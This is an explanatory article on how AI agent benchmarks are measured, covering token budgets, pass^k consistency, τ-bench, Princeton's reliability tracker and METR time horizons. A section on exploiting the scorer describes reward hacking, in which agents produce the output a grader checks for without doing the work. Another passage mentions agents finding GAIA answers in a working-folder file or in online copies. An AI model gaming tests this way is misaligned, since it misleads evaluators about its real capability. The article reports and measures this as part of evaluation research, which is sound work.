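| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
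| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

All six models' scores levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, but none had levelled off on Terminal-Bench even at 10 million tokens. The gain on Terminal-Bench was small partly because the study raised the budget for that benchmark so little.

These figures are somewhat high because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and users often can't check which answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether they were right and 8.3 when they weren't. The scaffold may also cause a plateau, and scores might rise again with a better one.

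AISI finds that success on its cybersecurity tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 12 points takes 16 times the tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but eventually more slowly than fresh attempts would if their success grew logarithmically.

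The study measures quality in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts will beat a single further attempt with odds of ten to one, so using ten times the tokens always adds 400 points if someone can pick the best attempt. At small budgets, several agents gained more than that by continuing to work on one attempt. At the largest budgets they all gained less, and starting new attempts would have been a better use of the tokens.

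*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that performance plateaued in longer runs across ten models. Extra attempts had limited benefit because the agents often couldn't tell which of their answers was right.

### Whether newer models gain more

If newer models gain more from each increase in budget, a low limit hides part of their lead. Suppose an old version scores 20% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a new one scores 30% and gains 15:

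| Budget | Old version | New version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10 million tokens | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| 100 million tokens | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this pattern on the institute's cybersecurity tasks. It estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

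One reason is that long tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. So a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models can solve. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some comparisons, because without it the models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle.

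McFadyen and colleagues found similar evidence on FrontierMath, where Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than their successors, although that test had only 12 problems. On all six benchmarks they analysed task by task, newer versions solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and on five they also solved such tasks more consistently.

But newer models' advantage depends on how the tester spends the extra tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget among ten separate attempts, newer models gained less from the split than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who raises the budget by adding attempts may therefore see the older model catch up.

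A low token limit can also exaggerate the gap. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Suppose two versions can solve the same tasks, but the old one typically needs 4 million tokens and the new one 1 million. The new version would look far more capable with a limit of 2 million tokens, but the two would score the same with a limit of 10 million. When both versions are run at a low limit and a much higher one, the gap shrinks at the higher limit if the new version mainly uses fewer tokens, and grows if it can solve harder tasks.

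## Consistency across repeated runs

Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one. An agent that serves customers usually can't choose among attempts this way, because it can't refund an order four times and keep the best result. It matters more how consistently the agent gets the same request right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to measure this.

### A simulated customer

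Each τ-bench task has an agent, a database, a set of written rules and a customer, played by the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to work out how much each would save, tell her both amounts, and process only the return, which saves more. The grader checks that the database ends in the one correct state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts.

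There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the airline's rules are more complicated. The main results give the average success rate over at least three runs per task:

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4 (32k) | 56.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |

These scores are for a tool-calling scaffold, and they change a great deal with other scaffolds. The three GPT-4 models score too close together to rank, but all score far above GPT-3.5.

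Yao and colleagues also removed the written rules from the prompt. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so nearly all of GPT-4o's lead there came from using the rules. In retail, where the rules are closer to common sense, both models lost about 5 points and GPT-4o's lead stayed at about 42 points.

GPT-4o solved fewer than 25% of the retail tasks in all eight runs. If it had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, that figure would be only 2%. If it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would be 61%. GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

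Some of the variation came from the customer. The agent ran at temperature 0 but the customer ran at 1.0, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. This is realistic, but it means the result doesn't measure the agent's randomness alone.

### pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all of them do), a tester runs each task n times, with n at least k. Writing c for the number of successful runs and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates are

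pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, the five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of these pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because a lucky extra success raises the square by more than an unlucky failure lowers it.

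Two models with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of solving each of ten tasks, while model B always solves six of them and never solves the other four:

| Attempts | A: at least one succeeds | A: all succeed | B: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 13% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% | 60% |

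Model A is better for writing programs that a test suite can check, since a few retries will solve almost every task. Model B is better for customer service. A company can find B's four weak tasks in a trial, assign them to staff and leave the other six to the agent, but dividing the tasks this way would not help with A.

Pass^k also rises when a model gets more accurate, so measuring consistency separately from accuracy requires a different formula. If model A's success rate on every task went from 60% to 90%, pass^4 would rise from 13% to 66%.

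### Fifteen models and twelve measures

To do this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used GAIA's 165 questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24, in which other researchers had found errors, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's scores still include them.

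Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Their twelve measures cover four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost and time |
| Robustness | accuracy kept despite tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions |
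| Predictability | how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, how well it separates successes from failures, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Safety is excluded so that good results on the other measures can't hide a rare disaster.

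For outcomes, the formula is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the runs that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. With very many runs, model A would score 0.04 and model B would score 1.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. Its pages for Claude 3.5 Haiku, o1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 roughly show progress on the airline tasks. For o1 and GPT-5.5, the pattern of the scores indicates which ones are from τ-bench.

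| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 42.3% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 72.3% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | December 2025 | 67.7% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The first three rows date from before the group corrected a mistake in the outcome formula, but the correction would raise their reliability by a few hundredths at most. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. All runs agreed on 11 of 26 tasks for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 14 of 26 for GPT-5.2. This three-task difference is less than one standard error, although GPT-5.2 was 25 points more accurate.

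On GAIA, accuracy rose from 34.7% for o1 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Between these tests, the group blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file in the agent's working folder and copies of the benchmark online. This probably made the test harder for GPT-5.5, so the true rise in accuracy may be larger.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude from all 15 models that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents became much better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they didn't get better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

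### Did reliability really lag?

Comparing a rise in accuracy with a rise in reliability requires accounting for their different scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 in reliability, which leaves much less room to improve. The two scores are also closely correlated across the agents (0.92).

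The parts of the reliability score behave very differently:

| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The weakest and strongest agents differ greatly in predictability but little in robustness, so the size of the gap depends on which of these a user cares about. An outside review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that the study gives no principled guidance on how to weight the measures, and that correlated measures may count the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues agree that these choices are subjective and invite users to set their own weights.

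Robustness had little room to rise, because eight of the 15 agents, including the least accurate, already scored a perfect 1.00 for coping with tool faults. The test was also mild. The software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the study's pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a failure that the agent has to handle.

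Part of the link between predictability and accuracy is built into the formula. The Brier measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success is 1 and a failure is 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. It would appear to become more predictable just by solving more tasks, even though its confidence still couldn't be used to tell which tasks it would solve.

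Outcome consistency can fall as a model improves, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the others, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55. A new version that goes from failing nearly every task to solving half of them may therefore look less reliable than its predecessor.

With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.20 on average instead of 0, which makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for ordinary models, but the reasoning models don't offer this setting and used their defaults, so many of the newer models may have run with more randomness than the older ones.

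The study shows that leading agents are still inconsistent. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. Given how the formula treats mixed results, each must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others on somewhere between 14% and 30% of the tasks. The study doesn't establish how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because another reasonable choice of measures and weights would give a different answer.

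### Easy questions, asked four ways

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same inconsistency in questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The prompts need no tools, so a scaffold can't affect the result.

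The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires one success in four, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires success on all four. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%.

Most of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each of four attempts and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all four right 88.5% of the time. For the leading models, single-try accuracy therefore mostly predicts the strict score, though the strict score shows more vividly what a 3% error rate means to someone who relies on the model repeatedly.

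The strict score, family pass^4, is more useful for telling models apart. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%. Counting any success in four tries would therefore make all 12 look about equally good. Unrelated mistakes are again enough to explain the gap between the two scores, since a model that is right 66% of the time would score about 99% on pass@4 and 19% on pass^4.

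The exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that had already caused failures. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection also favours newer versions of these models. Some questions qualified only because GPT-5.5 made a chance mistake, so GPT-5.5 is tested on questions chosen partly for its own failures, whereas none were chosen for its successors' failures.

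Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which suggests that many of the failures come from misreading the picture rather than careless reasoning. On questions with pictures, a consistency score partly measures visual perception.

### Part of capability, or separate from it?

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy. They accept that the two meet at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from that point, and the researchers expect new and harder benchmarks to keep them there. Below 100%, two agents can have the same accuracy while one fails on the same tasks in every run and the other fails on different tasks each time. Developers can investigate the first agent's failures and put safeguards around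 them, as with model B above, but this is much harder to do for the second agent.

The opposing view is that an unreliable agent lacks an ability. Toloka, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, argues this in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. In its tests of routine office work, the best model completed 52% of the tasks reliably. Toloka reports that retrying tends to produce the same wrong answer, that models from rival companies fail the same task in the same way, and that upgrading to a new version doesn't help. It concludes that the agents don't understand what counts as a correct result under a particular set of rules.

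Failures of that kind are like model B's four unsolved tasks, and it is reasonable to call them a lack of capability. But they can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o was able to do many τ-bench tasks but solved them only in some runs, and the same was true of the leading agents in the Princeton study.

Long tasks are a better reason to count consistency as part of capability. A small difference in consistency on single steps can determine whether an agent completes a long task, as with the long competition plans. For the same reason, a model's time horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

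If capability means what a model can do in some reasonable scaffold, whether model A is more capable than model B depends on whether the scaffold can check the work. If it can, A is more capable, because retries make an inconsistent model dependable. A's occasional successes on hard tasks matter much less when a mistake is final, as when an agent charges the wrong card.

For comparing two versions, the same set of repeated runs can show which kind of improvement has taken place. Both of these hypothetical upgrades raise the average score from 60% to 90%:

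| Upgrade | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| From a 60% to a 90% chance on every task | 97% to 100% | 13% to 66% |
| From always solving six tasks in ten to always solving nine | 60% to 90% | 60% to 90% |

In the first case, the new version more consistently solves tasks that the old version could solve with a few retries. In the second, it solves three tasks that the old version never solved. A single run of each version would show the same 30-point gain in both cases.

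## METR's time horizons

A benchmark score is the percentage of a particular set of tasks that a model completes, so a score from 2023 is of little use for comparing that model with those tested on harder benchmarks in 2026. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, puts models from different years on one scale using the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

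The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

### Fitting the curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals to attempt a task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate.

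Each model attempts every task several times, currently six. In a March research note, METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. The horizon for any other success rate p is then

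h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's first results for GPT-5, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the curve then gives GPT-5 the following chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
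| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Which versions the intervals separate

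METR's original estimate for GPT-3.5 was 36 seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for some later models on a larger set of tasks. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
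| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-4 is clearly ahead of GPT-3.5, since even the lower end of the March version's original interval is four times GPT-3.5's estimate. This test doesn't distinguish the March and November versions of GPT-4. The November version's horizon appeared 57% longer than the March version's on the original tasks, but the two are equal on the larger set.

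GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far apart on either set of tasks. From Sonnet onwards, each model's interval overlaps with the next one's, but this doesn't prove that neighbouring models are equally capable. Much of each interval's width comes from METR's choice of tasks, and most of that uncertainty would cancel in a task-by-task comparison.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. In this range, a small improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon several times over. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

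### The position in November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

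The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. A rise from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months would be a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than the reported trend. But the two figures come from different tasks, so this rate reflects the change of test as well as progress.

### How new tasks changed the results

The January 2026 update shows how much changing the tasks can affect the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for the older models mostly fell, and those for the newer ones rose.

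GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks, and 59 times as long on the larger set. The models came out 21 months apart, so comparing only these two would give a doubling time of 5.2 months on the original tasks and 3.6 months on the larger set.

The trend across all models released since 2023 changed less, from doubling every 165 days to doubling every 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the models before 2023.

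### Scaffolds and token budgets

METR has used different scaffolds for different models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most of the earlier models ran in one scaffold, with small changes for o1 and o1-preview. METR now tries a new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, and fixes technical problems before running the main test. Because the development tasks are separate, METR is less likely to tune a scaffold to the test. But a newer model may still benefit from a better scaffold than its predecessor had.

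When METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source system, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. The scaffolds and prompts also differed somewhat:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
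| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared the results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other differences could be due to chance. Even so, Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's in one system and 2.1 times o3's in the other. On the larger set of tasks, three models' horizons differed by at most 3 minutes between the two systems.

This check covers only METR's own two setups. It doesn't measure how much a model gains from running in its developer's product, and that gain can be large, as it was for GPT-5 in Codex.

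METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, but it doesn't publish how much its token limits affect the results. If the limits held back any models, it was most likely the newest ones, as on the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks.

### Exploiting the scorer

An agent can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, for example by producing the output the program checks for without doing the work. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and human readers, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore a suspicious run. Some of the tasks METR removed or revised in January 2026 had been easy to exploit.

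In describing these checks, METR doesn't say how many runs it rescores, but the formula shows how much undetected cases would raise the horizon. If 10% of GPT-5's failed runs had been scored as passes because of exploits that nobody noticed, the measured success rate would reach 50% at the task length where the true rate is 44%, and the horizon would rise from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. If a quarter had, the horizon would be over 5 hours.

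Exploiting the scorer distorts the comparison between two versions only if one does it more than the other, as happened with the leaked solutions in Cursor's test of two Claude Opus versions.

### Too few long tasks

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. The strongest models solve most of the suite, so a few long tasks largely determine their horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, but only 4 of them reliably. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

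METR's March research note estimates how much several choices affect the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Source of error | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range from 0% to 60% |

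The note also describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. METR corrected it that month, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The public tasks matter because developers might have trained on them. Removing them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' horizons change little, so Opus 4.6's falls from about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's to about 1.4 times. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

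Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these particular tasks. METR thinks the successes are genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation tasks. If so, the change happened because a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon, not because those tasks are flawed.

METR used even less evidence to compare two newer models. In a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It bases this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

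### Horizons at 50% and 80%

A user who can't check an agent's work may care more about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. According to the first estimates, as relayed by tdo, the 50% horizon rose by about half from o3 to GPT-5, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. Over the longer run, METR finds similar trends at both levels.

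The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends partly on the curve METR fits. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models sometimes do. A few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A new version that only fixed its predecessor's careless mistakes could therefore appear to have a shorter 50% horizon.

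One remedy is to use the same slope β for every model. METR found that this predicts results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each model, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. But with a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the curve can't show whether a new version has improved more at one success rate than at the other.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model keeps the common slope but lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. It predicts success better than METR's curves and most changes the horizons of language models in the 2-to-15-minute range. They also measured each language model's ability directly, without using minutes or hours. After rescaling, this measure is almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore rank and space the language models well even where its labels in minutes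 are misleading.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also questions what a long horizon means for ordinary work, comparing METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and were not measured by METR.

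METR's results page already warned against reading horizons this way. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would usually be faster.

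If real tasks were always 33 times as hard as benchmark tasks, a newer version would still lead an older one by the same ratio. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that is right, part of the measured difference between recent versions doesn't carry over to everyday research work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons, so a 2-hour horizon on software doesn't mean a 2-hour horizon on everything. The method hardly works for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that in video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it.

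Cotra points out that people usually divide a project of many months into smaller pieces, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work through much larger projects. A difference between a one-month and a one-year horizon might then mean little. METR tries to avoid this problem by using tasks that are hard to split up, and it counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather than as a single 1,000-hour task.

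### A trend or a pair of models

If two models have horizons h₁ and h₂ and came out a time Δt apart, the doubling time between them is

Δt / log₂(h₂/h₁)

Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. If horizons double every 4 months, its horizon should be 1.54 times as long. An error of 1.5 times in the ratio between the two horizons could make the measured ratio as low as 1.03 or as high as 2.31. Over three years, the same trend would produce nine doublings, and an error of that size at one end would change the measured number of doublings by only 6.5%. Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect further, because errors that affect single models partly cancel.

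*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

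Errors that multiply every model's horizon by the same factor don't change the doubling time or the ratio between two models' horizons, so the factor of 2.3 isn't itself a reason to distrust a comparison of two models. Such a comparison is easily distorted by errors that affect one model more than the other, such as an unsuitable scaffold or a few tasks that happen to suit one of them.

Averaging over more models doesn't remove an error that grows with the models' release dates. Suppose that some bias has no effect at first but doubles the measured horizons after three years. A true doubling time of 4 months would then look like 3.6 months, however many models were on the chart. Several of the problems above could act this way:

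- The longest human times are probably too high, because an error that makes a task seem longer also makes it more likely to be among the longest. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but hardly changes those of models before Opus 4.5.
- People who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones. The long tasks would then seem too short, and progress would be faster than METR's trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.
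- Newer models may exploit the scorer more often or run in better scaffolds.
- Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks METR measures best. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much.
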